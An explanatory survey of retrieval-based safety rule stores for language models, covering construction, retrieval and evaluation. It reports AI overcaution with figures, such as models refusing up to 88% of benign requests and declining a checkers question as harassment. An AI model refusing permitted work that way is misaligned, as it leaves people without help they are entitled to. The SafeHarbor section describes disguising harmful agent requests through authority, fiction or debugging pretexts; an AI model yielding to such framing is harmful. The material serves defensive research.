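# Hierarchical safety knowledge bases for guiding language models at inference time

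## What a safety knowledge base is and how a model uses one

A safety knowledge base is an external store of written safety guidance that a system searches while a language model is in use. A language model is a neural network that writes text a fragment at a time, based on its weights (the numerical settings learned in training) and the text it receives with each request. Software finds the guidance relevant to a request and adds it to that text before the model answers. Developers can change a rule by editing the store, without any retraining. A hierarchical knowledge base organizes its entries into levels, from general principles down to specific rules and worked examples. Researchers have built such stores for chat assistants, for agents (models that act through software tools) and for code generation.

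### Three places to keep safety guidance

Safety training puts guidance into a model's weights. Developers fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of good answers or on human ratings of its answers. In a variant called context distillation, the training answers come from a model that was shown the rules, and the trained model learns to answer the same way without seeing them. Changing a rule therefore requires another round of training.

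A system prompt is text that an operator places before every conversation. The operator can edit it in minutes, but every request gets the same text. Potham (2025) argues in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles* that training gives consistent behaviour but no flexibility at run time, while rules in a prompt are flexible but models follow them unevenly.

An external store differs from the system prompt mainly in selecting which rules the model sees. In most designs, the retrieved rules still reach the model as prompt text, so a knowledge base has the same problem of uneven compliance that Potham measured. The options can also be combined, and a store is usually added to a model that has already had safety training.

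### Why one long prompt is a poor substitute

The obvious alternative to searching is to paste every rule into the system prompt, but some stores are too large for that. *Align on the Fly* (Xu and colleagues, 2023) assembled 957,778 rules, nearly all of them provisions of Chinese law. Even at one token (a word or part of a word) per rule, they would almost fill the one-million-token windows of the largest current models. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiled only 107 rules in 21 categories. These would easily fit in a prompt, so the question is how the rules that a query doesn't need affect the answers.

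Models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gave five models between 10 and 160 simultaneous rules, such as word counts and required words. With 80 rules, no answer from any model met all of them, regardless of the format or where the rules were placed. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, used a simpler task, replacing words in meaningless text, and estimated that GPT-4o mini, a small older model, could follow up to 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of replacements right. Instructions also interfere with one another. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed a limit on characters per line 99% of the time when that was the only instruction, but 20% of the time when there were five others.

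These results probably overstate the problem for safety rules. Eliav's score counts an answer as a success only if it satisfies all 80 rules, so a model that meets each rule 95% of the time, independently, would succeed in fewer than 2% of answers. All of his rules also apply to every answer, whereas most of a safety policy is irrelevant to any particular request. Kutomanov's review of the field also mentions a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which a parallel task reduced compliance with many instructions but barely affected compliance with prohibitions, the form most safety rules take.

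Over-refusal, declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, is the more direct evidence against the long prompt. Wang and colleagues tested three sizes of the open model Qwen3 under five conditions: no safety text, a one-sentence reminder, a longer prompt naming all 21 categories, three rules retrieved automatically for each request, and a search tool that the model could call when it suspected a problem. Under the longer prompt, models wrongly matched harmless requests to prohibited categories and refused them. The prompt listed only category titles, so its length cannot fully explain these refusals.

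Automatic retrieval produced the same unwarranted refusals, so replacing a long prompt with a search is not enough to prevent them. The search tool gave the best balance, but some of its advantage may come from the wording of the prompts. The automatic-retrieval prompt had instructions on what the model must never provide, while the tool prompt had instructions to work out whether the request was harmful or normal.

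A fixed prompt also treats all users alike. *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Hu, Dong and Huang, 2024) describes a police officer with verified credentials who gets the same refusals as anyone else when researching crime. The paper's system searches a store with levels of confidentiality and limits how much it returns based on a trust score, which is computed from the user's past behaviour and confirmed credentials.

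### What the store holds

A **rule** is a written statement of what the model should or should not do under stated conditions. Rules vary widely in breadth. *MENTOR* (Shan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) arranges its rules in a tree four levels deep. One of its broad finance rules is "Promote Fair Competition", and a rule at the lowest level covers "horizontal price-fixing", which is agreement on prices among competitors.

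A **constraint** is a condition that a person or system can check an output or action against. Potham's test agents moved around a small grid and had to avoid red tiles, so a program could check whether an agent had complied from its position. No program could check a rule to promote fair competition that way. A broad rule often needs several constraints beneath it before a system can enforce any part of it mechanically.

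An **exemplar** is a stored worked example, such as a request with a safe answer or a piece of vulnerable code with its fix. It can show things that are hard to write as rules, such as how much to explain when declining a request.

An **exemption** is a rule that marks a legitimate case similar to a prohibited one. *SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a store of safety rules for tool-using agents, pairs each prohibition with an exemption drawn from similar but benign cases, so a search that finds one also finds the other.

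### How a search finds the right entries

Retrieval selects the stored entries most relevant to a request. The simplest method compares words. BM25, the standard keyword-search formula, scores each entry by the words it shares with the request. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and the formula adjusts for length because long entries contain more words to match. BM25 is very good at matching exact names and clause numbers but bad at matching paraphrases. For example, "coordinating pricing to ensure market stability" and "horizontal price-fixing" share no whole word, so a keyword search scores the match at zero unless it first reduces words to their stems.

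Embeddings address paraphrase. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that represents a text, and a separate model produces it in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. For vectors *a* and *b* it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where *a* · *b* multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If every vector has length 1, as in SafeHarbor, the denominator is 1 and only the sum of products remains.

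Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. Two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the pricing request has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and the store contains four entries, all with invented vectors of length 1:

| Stored entry | Vector | Similarity to the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule against horizontal price-fixing | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Principle of fair competition | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |
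| Exemption for compliance training | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.60 = 0.60 |
| Rule on medication doses | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 |

Top-k retrieval returns the *k* highest-scoring entries. With *k* = 2, the model would receive the prohibition and the principle but not the exemption. Raising *k* to 3 adds the exemption, and raising it to 4 also adds a rule about medicine.

*Align on the Fly* gives some idea of how the retrieval limit affects accuracy. Its system embedded each multiple-choice question about the law, fetched the most similar legal rules and passed both to the model. XuanYuan-70B scored 84.7% without rules, 86.6% with a retrieval limit of 200, 94.2% at 1,000 and 93.4% at 2,000. ChatGLM3 also peaked at 1,000 and then lost up to 1.7 percentage points, which the paper tentatively attributes to irrelevant text. That is at most seven of the 411 questions, so the evidence for the early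 gain is much stronger than the evidence for the later decline. The test also favored retrieval, since the questions came from rules already in the store. Even so, GPT-4 scored 94.7% with retrieved rules and 97.8% with the exact rules behind each question, a gap that roughly measures what the search missed.

### One request from start to finish

Shan and colleagues show why broad rules are not enough with the example of a manager who asks a business assistant for help "coordinating pricing to ensure market stability". The request sounds responsible and doesn't mention an offence, so a model applying only the principle of fair competition may not flag it. The specific rule on price-fixing fits the request much better.

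Suppose the store also contains an exemption for compliance training and an example answer (neither is in MENTOR's own example). The system embeds the request, searches the store, retrieves all four entries and places them in the prompt with the manager's words. The model now has grounds to consider who is coordinating with whom, because the specific rule prohibits aligning prices with rivals, while aligning them across a company's own branches is ordinary business. The request doesn't mention training, so the exemption does not apply. Following the example answer, the model declines to help competitors agree on prices, explains the legal risk in a sentence, and offers to help the company set its own prices independently. A checker may then compare the draft with the rules before the manager sees it. If the manager had wanted a scenario for teaching staff to recognise cartels, the same search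 should have led to a helpful answer.

### Where the idea came from

Wang and colleagues trace the use of context for safety to the self-reminder of Xie and colleagues (2023), which uses no knowledge base, only a few sentences in the system prompt telling the model to behave responsibly. Researchers now use self-reminders mainly as a baseline for methods that supply guidance specific to the request. Shan and colleagues measured jailbreak success rate (JSR), which in their study is the share of answers that a language model acting as judge rates below the highest safety level, whether or not the user meant harm. Averaged over three models and three business and education domains, a self-reminder cut JSR from 63.2% to 14.7%. MENTOR, a pipeline that adds retrieved rules and revises answers that fail a check, cut it to 4.2%, so the self-reminder alone achieved most of that reduction. MENTOR also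 had an advantage, because it used the same judge to decide which answers needed revising.

Meade and colleagues (2023) placed examples of safe dialogue in the model's context to make its responses safer. This method relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples without any change to its weights. Later systems often turn cases into written guidance. For example, SafeHarbor derives its prohibitions from records of harmful agent behaviour and its exemptions from benign records.

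*Align on the Fly* moved the rules into an external memory in December 2023. It narrowed its searches by topic, and for legal questions by the province named in the question, but the rules within each collection formed a flat list. Two months later, *SoFA* (2024) trained models to follow prioritised rules supplied at run time. Later systems such as MENTOR and SafeHarbor organise their rules into trees and clusters, and Wang and colleagues let the model decide when to look up rules instead of making every lookup compulsory.

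### The two ways to be wrong

A safety system can let an unsafe answer through, or it can refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. Researchers estimate the first error rate on harmful requests and the second on harmless requests, preferably ones that look suspicious. Either rate alone is trivial to bring to zero, the first by refusing every request and the second by refusing none.

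A high refusal rate can be misleading on its own. Liu and colleagues report that SafeHarbor, used with GPT-4o, refused more than 93% of harmful requests, but its best score for usefulness on benign tasks was 63.6%. Much legitimate work therefore went undone, though some of the shortfall may come from tasks the agent attempted and failed rather than refused. The exemptions are meant to help with benign tasks by keeping prohibitions from blocking valid instructions that are close to harmful ones.

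The results of Wang and colleagues also need to be read for both safety and over-refusal. Their largest model, Qwen3-14B, answered safely on 73.8% of the safety tests with no safety text, 88.7% with the one-sentence reminder and 97.7% with the search tool, before any training in its use. Over-refusal also rose, from 5.9% to 14.4% to 28.4%. The last figure is an average across test sets with very different rates. The model with the tool refused 14% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 81% in OR-Bench-Hard, which collects especially difficult cases, so an over-refusal figure means little without the name of the test. Some refusals are absurd. For example, one model that had learned safety rules through fine-tuning declined to explain how a user might beat his wife at checkers because it classified the question as harassment.

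Ordinary usefulness tests reveal little about how a model handles legitimate questions that resemble prohibited ones, such as a compliance officer asking how cartels operate. Shan and colleagues report that rule-guided answers lost only about 1% in quality on benign education and finance tasks. That is reassuring about routine work, but those tasks were not chosen for their resemblance to prohibited ones.

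Safety results for agents can also mislead, because an agent can avoid harm by being bad at its task. In Potham's pilot, a rule against red tiles cut average task success from 80% to 14% in a layout that had a safe detour. Another rule forbade picking up a blue key. Llama 4 Scout obeyed it 95% of the time and the more capable Llama 4 Maverick only 30%, largely because Scout often failed to pick up objects at all. The models are old and each condition had only ten trials, but a low violation rate can mislead in any agent test that does not also report how often the agent finished its task.

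## Building the levels of the knowledge base

The rule on horizontal price-fixing catches the manager's request because it is several levels more specific than the principle of fair competition. To create those levels, experts can write the rules as a tree, developers can take categories from an existing taxonomy, a language model can rewrite published standards in a fixed format, or a clustering algorithm can group records of past attacks.

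Levels can hold guidance of different breadth, so that the model receives a principle along with a precise rule. They can also narrow the search to one part of the knowledge base. Some systems use levels for only one of these purposes.

### Trees written by experts

Shan and colleagues had domain experts write MENTOR's rule tree from the top down. Every level contains rules that the model can receive, and a search returns the best-matching rules at the bottom and broader ones from the path above them. The depth is adjustable, but Shan and colleagues chose four levels because trees with two or three often contained only coarse principles, which can miss requests like the manager's.

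That is plausible, but the main text has no experiment comparing trees of different depths. The number of levels matters because each new level multiplies the number of rules to be written. If there were five rules at the top and every rule had five more specific ones beneath it, a three-level tree would contain 155 rules and a four-level tree 780.

The experts' rules clearly help. When Shan and colleagues removed both the expert tree and the rules that MENTOR had learned from earlier corrections, the jailbreak success rate was 30.6% for GPT-4o, 12.6% for Qwen3-235B and 37.1% for DeepSeek-R1. With the expert tree alone, the rates were 17.9%, 6.9% and 13.1%. These figures don't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of arranging them in a tree, and a flat list of the most specific rules might have done just as well.

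### Turning past vulnerabilities into guidelines

In software security, much of the classification already exists. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of more than 900 types of software weakness, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into ordinary input. *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) uses CWE types as the upper level of a knowledge base for code generation. Each type has written guidance, and short code examples form the level below.

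CWE's descriptions explain each type of weakness but don't give a usable fix. According to Shi and Zhang, earlier work found that adding these descriptions to a prompt did not significantly improve the security of generated code. They therefore kept CWE's categories and wrote new content from real cases.

The knowledge base draws on 704 vulnerabilities with fixes, 372 in Python and 332 in C or C++, from the training data of an earlier system called SafeCoder. Each record has the vulnerable code, the repaired code and a CWE label. The system groups the records by label and splits each group into batches of up to ten. GPT-4o summarises each batch, then summarises the summaries, again up to ten at a time, until one remains for each CWE type. The Python records cover nine types, with about 41 records per type on average. A group of that size needs five first-round summaries and one merge.

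This process produces two texts for each CWE type. One is a list of guidelines, each a single sentence on how to avoid the weakness. The other is a description of the weakness's causes, which the system later uses for searching. When GPT-4o merges lists of guidelines, it is instructed to combine only guidelines with identical meanings. This should preserve distinct advice but makes the lists longer.

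The lower level needs different treatment because most of the code in a real repair is unrelated to the fix. One of the 704 records is a web page handler of about 50 lines, from a tool that manages server settings. The handler checks the user's permissions, reads the current settings from a database, displays a form, parses whatever the user submits and saves it. The submitted text is in YAML, a format for configuration files. The original code parsed it with `yaml.load`, which can run code hidden in the text. The fix changed only that line, to call `yaml.safe_load` instead.

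Shi and Zhang extract the relevant lines with program slicing, a standard technique for finding the parts of a program that affect a given statement or depend on it:

1. The system builds a graph with a node for every statement. An edge connects two statements if one uses data that the other produces, or if one determines whether the other runs.
2. It marks the statements that the patch deleted as the vulnerable points and the statements that it added as the secure points.
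3. It follows the edges for up to two steps in both directions from each point and keeps the statements it reaches.
4. It compares the vulnerable and secure slices and fills in unchanged lines that one of them lacks.

In the YAML example, slicing should keep the line that reads the submitted text from the form and the check that the parsed result is a dictionary. It should remove the initial database query and the logging. Across the whole collection, slicing cut the average vulnerable example from 89.5 lines to 16.1 and the average secure example from 91.3 to 17.3.

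### Does the processing matter?

Shi and Zhang tested the construction steps on CodeGuard+, a set of 94 security-sensitive coding tasks. Their main measure, SecurePass@1, is the percentage of generated programs that pass both the functional tests and a scan by CodeQL, a tool that looks for known kinds of flaw. The functional tests matter because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. In the "without construction" condition, the system searched the raw records and gave them directly to the model. In the "without slicing" condition, it kept the guidelines but used the full code examples.

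| Model | No knowledge base | Without construction | Without slicing | Full RESCUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59.7 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.2 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 64.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.7 | 45.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

For two of the three models, adding raw security data was worse than adding nothing. Most of the harm was to the programs' basic function. Compared with the unaided models, the share of programs passing the functional tests fell by 5.8 points for DeepSeek, 7.9 for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama. This fits Shi and Zhang's explanation that unrelated logic in the examples distracts the model from its task. The results also mean a team cannot expect to improve security just by connecting a model to a database of past vulnerabilities.

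The case for slicing is weaker. Removing it lowered the scores by 4.6, 2.2 and 3.5 points, on a benchmark where one task is worth about one point. When Shi and Zhang searched with sliced code but put the full code in the prompt, Qwen scored 66.1, slightly better than with slices throughout. Slicing does shorten prompts, though. The average input was 27% to 43% longer without it, depending on the model.

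The choice of summarising model also matters more than Shi and Zhang suggest. They replaced GPT-4o with three open models and concluded that the gains came from the pipeline rather than from GPT-4o. That holds when DeepSeek-V3 generates the code, since it scored between 68.6 and 71.5 whichever model wrote the guidelines. But Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 64.8 with GPT-4o's summaries to between 55.6 and 60.7 with the others, and Llama3.1-8B scored 51.2 with its own summaries, below its unaided 53.7. Smaller generators seem to need better-written guidance, so it is probably worth paying for a better summarising model, especially as the step runs only once.

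### Standards in a fixed format

A store built from past vulnerabilities reflects whatever developers happened to get wrong and report. Published standards are more deliberate. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MACGEN*, built their store from secure coding rules by CERT, a long-running computer security programme, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security. The documents came as PDFs and web text with inconsistent formatting, which makes them hard to search. A language model therefore rewrote each guideline into four fields: WHAT, WHY, HOW and EXAMPLE. The YAML lesson could look like this in that format:

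| Field | Illustrative entry |
| --- | --- |
| WHAT | Do not parse untrusted YAML with `yaml.load` |
| WHY | An attacker can hide code in the text, and the parser may run it |
| HOW | Call `yaml.safe_load`, which only creates basic data types |
| EXAMPLE | `data = yaml.safe_load(text)` |

Each entry now covers the range from general to specific, and the store is a flat collection. One match returns the rule, its reason, the method and a sample together, whereas a search through a tree has to collect these from different places and may miss one. The drawback is repetition, since twenty entries on untrusted input would each explain why it is dangerous. Rewriting with a model can also introduce errors that appear to have the authority of the standard, so somebody should compare the entries with the originals.

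Yu and colleagues object that the guidelines in stores like RESCUE's aren't tailored to a task's variable names, function signatures or control flow, so the model still has to work out how to apply them. They also object that code examples take a lot of work to collect and are specific to one language. RESCUE's results weaken the objection about languages. When Shi and Zhang tested it on Go and JavaScript, neither of which the store covers, SecurePass@1 rose by 4 to 21 points for three models. The lessons seem to transfer, although each language had only about two dozen tasks.

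MACGEN addresses the other objection by having a second model turn the retrieved entries into instructions for the specific task. Yu and colleagues report results on CWEval, a set of 119 coding tasks that checks security by running the programs. MACGEN raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure by an average of 19.6 percentage points across six models, compared with 13.0 for RESCUE. But MACGEN also plans the program before writing it and revises it after a review, so the comparison can't show which store is better.

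### Clusters learned from attacks

Clustering can build the levels from records of behaviour alone, without a taxonomy or a set of standards. Liu and colleagues built SafeHarbor's memory tree from a dataset of 4,956 harmful and 13,793 benign records for tool-using agents. Its upper nodes represent broad kinds of risk and are used only to direct the search. All the guidance is in the leaves, so the tree has no equivalent of MENTOR's general principles.

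Before writing any rules, a language model rewrites the harmful requests to disguise them. It hides the goal among innocent-sounding logistics, presents the request as an order from someone in authority, or frames it as fiction or training material. For example, a request to disable a content filter's log is presented as part of an authorised debugging session. When Liu and colleagues skipped this step, Qwen2.5-7B refused 25.0% of benign requests instead of 9.1%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose only from 89.2% to 92.0%. Disguising the requests apparently made the rules more precise rather than stricter.

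Algorithm 1 in the SafeHarbor paper then adds the harmful records to the tree one at a time. For each record, the system takes these steps:

1. It computes the record's embedding and finds the cluster with the most similar centroid. A centroid is the average of the vectors in a cluster.
2. It retrieves the three most similar benign records.
3. A language model compares the harmful record with the benign ones and writes a prohibition with a matching exemption.
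4. If the similarity to the centroid is below 0.5, the system starts a new cluster with this pair of rules.
5. Otherwise, it calculates the record's information gain, explained below. If the gain is above 0.7, it adds the pair to the cluster as a new leaf.
6. If the gain is 0.7 or less, it finds the most similar leaf in the cluster, and the language model merges the new pair into the rules already there.

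The similarity threshold controls how finely the tree divides the attacks. According to Liu and colleagues, a low threshold puts different kinds of attack into the same cluster, and a high one creates so many clusters that the general lesson is lost. They chose 0.5 because the retrieved rules matched the requests best at that value.

Merging keeps the tree from growing with every record, but it can remove detail. The merging prompt instructs the model to keep the more abstract and general version of the prohibition and to combine both sets of exemptions. Over many merges, a rule could become more like the coarse principles that Shan and colleagues found too vague, with a growing list of exceptions. RESCUE's instruction to combine only guidelines with identical meanings is less likely to remove detail.

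### Testing the information-gain formula

Merging can remove detail, so the test that decides between a new leaf and a merge is important. Liu and colleagues intend this test to detect novelty. They interpret a large gain to mean that the record is far from the centroid and that the current rules don't cover it, so it needs its own leaf.

The formula first turns the similarities within a cluster into shares that add up to 1. If member *i* has similarity *s*ᵢ to the centroid, its share is

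*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/γ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/γ),

where γ is a temperature, a number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the shares. The entropy of the cluster is

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Entropy measures, in bits, how evenly the shares are spread, and it is highest when they are all equal. The information gain is the entropy with the new record minus the entropy without it.

Suppose a cluster has three members, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the centroid. Each has a share of one third, and the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The table shows the effect of adding a fourth member while the centroid stays fixed. The paper doesn't give a temperature, so this example uses 0.1.

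| Similarity of the new record | Its share | Information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 25.0% | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 10.9% | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 4.3% | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.04 |

The gain falls as the record becomes more unusual, which is the opposite of the intended behaviour. This happens because a distant record gets too small a share to change the entropy much, while a typical record gets a full share and changes it most. Other temperatures alter the size of these differences but not their direction.

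None of these gains reaches the threshold of 0.7, and whether a gain can reach it depends heavily on the size of the cluster. In a cluster with two members, both vectors have length 1, so they are equally close to their average and the entropy is exactly 1 bit. Adding a third record can raise the entropy to at most 1.58 bits, so the gain is never more than 0.58 bits. In a cluster with one member, the gain is always exactly 1 bit if the system recalculates the centroid after adding the new record. Under that assumption, the second record in any cluster always gets its own leaf and the third never does, regardless of content. Larger clusters can pass the threshold only if their existing shares are markedly uneven.

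This criticism applies to the formula as printed. The appendix lists both thresholds but no temperature, and the released code may calculate the gain differently. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of about 0.6, which under the printed formula would require mostly very small or very uneven clusters. SafeHarbor's test results come from the code they ran, so an error in the formula would not invalidate them. But a system rebuilt from the paper would tend to merge unusual attacks into existing rules. A simpler test could use the radius that the paper already defines for each cluster, which is the distance from the centroid to the farthest member, and create a new leaf whenever a record falls outside it.

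### What extra levels buy and cost

The most direct evidence for a hierarchy is an experiment in which Liu and colleagues flattened SafeHarbor's tree into a list. With Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 89.2% to 48.9%, and refusals of benign ones rose from 9.1% to 37.3%. A system that had only become stricter or looser would have improved on one measure and worsened on the other, so the decline on both suggests that the model was receiving the wrong rules. The effect is large, but it comes from one small model. Liu and colleagues also don't specify whether the flat list kept the merged rules or stored the original ones separately, so some of the difference could come from merging.

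Shi and Zhang also found that searching by CWE type first and code example second, at its best setting, beat a search without levels for all three models they tried. However, they chose that setting using the same 94 tasks, which gives the hierarchy a small unfair advantage.

Broad categories are not much use without the levels below them. As a baseline, Liu and colleagues put the 14 risk categories of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, directly into the system prompt. GPT-4o then refused every harmful request but also 88.1% of the benign ones, up from 50.0% with no added text. Mistral-8B refused only 56.3% of the harmful requests and 1.1% of the benign ones. The categories left GPT-4o too strict and Mistral-8B too permissive, probably because a category name doesn't indicate where the boundary between harmful and benign requests lies.

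Deeper hierarchies also have drawbacks. If a search takes the wrong branch near the top, it can't reach any of the rules under the right one, however well they fit. Some rules belong in more than one place. A rule about sharing customer data with a competitor could go under privacy or under competition, and filing it in only one makes it harder to find from the other. Copying it into both means somebody has to update two versions.

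Too few levels can separate things that belong together. RESCUE treats each CWE type as its own group, although several types are variants of buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Shi and Zhang think the similarity between such types helps explain why the knowledge base improves code even for weaknesses it doesn't cover. An intermediate level for memory errors could hold the advice these types share in one place. The right depth therefore depends on the subject, and a builder could reasonably add a level only where requests keep matching a rule that is too broad to settle them.

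### Who decides the categories

When experts write the tree, an operator can at least identify them and ask why a rule is there, but experts can still disagree. Shan and colleagues had three experts review the queries for MENTOR's test set, using majority votes and a senior adjudicator for unresolved disagreements. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed within each domain. The rules and the test also reflect similar ideas about what is risky. For instance, both the rule tree and the test's list of financial risks include price coordination. A danger that no expert thought of would be missing from both, and the test score would not show the omission.

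Using CWE gives the categories a public definition that many organisations already share, but it can make a store look more complete than it is, because coverage still depends on the data. RESCUE's store has nine CWE types for Python and twelve for C and C++, out of more than 900 in the catalogue. Its test tasks include 15 Python types and seven C or C++ types that the store lacks. Across five models, the average gain in SecurePass@1 was 8.7 points on tasks whose type was in the store and 3.9 on the others, according to figures from Shi and Zhang.

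Clustering makes the decisions harder to see. The dataset's creators decide which behaviour counts as harmful, the embedding model determines which records are similar, and the thresholds set where one group ends. In SafeHarbor, a language model then gives each group a short topic name such as "File Deletion". Nobody has to approve the resulting categories, so an organisation would need to review them itself if it must justify its refusals to customers or regulators.

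All of these methods can also produce categories that don't suit the organisation using them. *SafePyramid* (2026), which presents a benchmark for guardrails (components that check a model's inputs and outputs), notes that real applications often have their own safety policies and can't rely on a predefined list of risks. A bank may forbid its assistant to recommend particular shares, while a finance course may need to discuss them in detail. Neither policy follows from a general category such as "financial advice". An operator can borrow the upper levels from experts or a public catalogue, but it will usually have to write some of the specific rules itself.

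## Finding the relevant entries

A rule must cover many cases, while a request concerns only one, so the two texts may have little in common. The manager who asked about "coordinating pricing" mentioned neither competitors nor an agreement. Programming requests have the same problem. In *Give LLMs a Security Course*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a request for a C function that writes the name and status of every task in a list to a buffer, a reserved area of memory. The relevant lesson is to avoid `sprintf`, which can write past the end of the buffer, but the request describes only what the code should do, not how it could go wrong.

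Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, measured how hard abstract rules are to find. Their benchmark, RuleWorld, contains 4.94 million invented rules such as "if X is happy, then X will go to the forest". The rules are deliberately odd so that a model can't answer from what it already knows. In one test, the search returned exactly as many rules as the question needed. With a pool of 100 rules in plain English, embeddings found 54% of the right ones and BM25 found 53%. With 10,000 rules, the figures fell to 22% for embeddings and 37% for BM25. Real safety rules are probably easier to tell apart than thousands of invented ones with similar wording, but a plain search can't reliably match a question to an abstract rule.

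A builder can narrow the gap between requests and entries by rewriting the request to resemble the entries or by indexing the entries under text that resembles requests.

### Rewriting the request

RESCUE, the knowledge base for secure code, rewrites the request. The model first drafts a program without security guidance, which reveals choices the request left open. For example, a request to save a user's settings may not mention YAML, but a draft that calls `yaml.load` gives the search an exact name to match. The model also writes a short paragraph on the most likely vulnerability and its cause. In Shi and Zhang's example, a function builds a game board from moves stored in a database. There is no mention of an attacker in the code, but the model identifies the vulnerability as SQL injection, which is also the name of a category in the store.

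The system then has three things to search with, which Shi and Zhang call facets:

- **Function calls in the draft.** BM25 compares them with the calls in stored vulnerabilities.
- **The likely cause.** An embedding search compares it with the causes recorded for each type of weakness.
- **The draft code.** An embedding search compares it with the stored secure examples.

The prompt for the likely cause refers to "the potential vulnerability", which implies that there is one, so the model will probably name something even when the task is harmless. In a code generator, this leads to some unnecessary advice. A chat assistant that had to name a likely harm in every request could retrieve prohibitions for harms nobody intended, which would increase over-refusal.

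Rewriting also takes time. With every step run in sequence, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B spent 2.8 seconds on the draft, 2.7 on the likely cause, 2.6 on searching and 3.2 on the final program, about four times as long in total as the draft took. For the larger DeepSeek-V3, the whole process took 2.4 times as long as the draft. The search took the smaller model nearly as long as writing the draft, though Shi and Zhang describe the search overhead as marginal. The draft and the likely cause don't depend on each other, so a system could produce them at the same time.

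### Indexing entries by what people ask for

CodeGuarder, a system built by Lin and colleagues, indexes past vulnerabilities by what the vulnerable code was meant to do. A language model writes these descriptions, and the search compares each request with them. The model that writes the program then receives the cause of the matching vulnerability and its fix. A safety store for a chat assistant could also search one text and give the model another. For example, it could index the rule on price-fixing by typical ways in which managers ask for help fixing prices.

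One request may also need several entries. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o write a function that copies a string, the program could overflow a buffer both where it allocated memory and where it copied the text. A single embedding of the whole request may not match the entry for either flaw well. CodeGuarder therefore has a language model split the request into sub-tasks and searches separately for each.

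Retrieval can return more guidance than the model can use, so CodeGuarder keeps at most five sub-tasks. It weights each retrieved entry by how often that kind of flaw appears in code written by language models, then ranks the sub-tasks by the total weight of their entries. A null-pointer error, in which a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing, has a weight of 0.40. Any flaw missing from the frequency table gets 0.01.

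SQL injection is missing from that table, which consists mainly of memory and arithmetic errors. In a web application with more than five sub-tasks, the method could pass over the step that builds a database query in favor of one that merely resembles old null-pointer bugs. Anyone reusing the method would need frequencies from their own kind of software.

CodeGuarder raised the share of programs that passed a security scan from 60.8% to 73.1%, averaged over four models and four languages. The prompts included ordinary code examples both with and without CodeGuarder. The figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the splitting contributed.

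Splitting a request into sub-tasks is riskier when the harm comes from combining the steps. Liu and colleagues describe a request to find an unprofessional photo on a woman's Instagram account, work out where she is employed, find a contact address there and report her. Each step alone could be part of ordinary research. Searching with only the sub-tasks might not retrieve any rule on harassment, so the system should also search with the complete request.

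### Combining several rankings

RESCUE's facets each produce a separate ranking of the entries. Their scores can't simply be added, because BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids this problem by using only an entry's position in each ranking. An entry at rank *r* receives 1/(*r* + α), where α is a smoothing constant, and the system adds up these amounts over all the rankings. Shi and Zhang add a filter:

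RRF(*d*) = Σᵢ *V*ᵢ(*d*) / (*r*ᵢ(*d*) + α).

Here *r*ᵢ(*d*) is the rank of entry *d* on facet *i*. The filter *V*ᵢ(*d*) is 1 if the entry is in the top ten on that facet and its score is above a set threshold, and 0 otherwise. An entry at rank 11 or lower gets nothing from that facet. The smoothing constant is 60, which gives these scores:

| Entry's position | Calculation | Fused score |
| --- | --- | --- |
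| First on one facet, filtered out on the others | 1/61 | 0.0164 |
| Tenth on two facets | 1/70 + 1/70 | 0.0286 |
| First on two facets | 1/61 + 1/61 | 0.0328 |
| Tenth on three facets | 1/70 + 1/70 + 1/70 | 0.0429 |

With these settings, the fusion effectively orders entries by how many facets accept them and uses the ranks only to break ties. An entry that comes tenth on two facets scores higher than one that comes first on a single facet, and the worst possible score with three facets is higher than the best possible score with two.

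Voting makes sense if the facets are about equally reliable. If one facet is much more reliable than the others, its best match can rank below an entry that is a mediocre match on two facets. Lowering the smoothing constant gives more weight to top positions. With a constant of 1, for example, a single first place scores 0.50 and two tenth places score 0.18 in total.

The filter seems to help. Compared with standard fusion, it raised SecurePass@1, the percentage of programs that are both correct and secure, from 54.8 to 56.2 for Llama3.1-8B and from 57.2 to 64.8 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The thresholds probably account for most of the improvement at the category level, because the Python part of the store has only nine types of weakness, so every type ranks in the top ten when the search is limited to Python.

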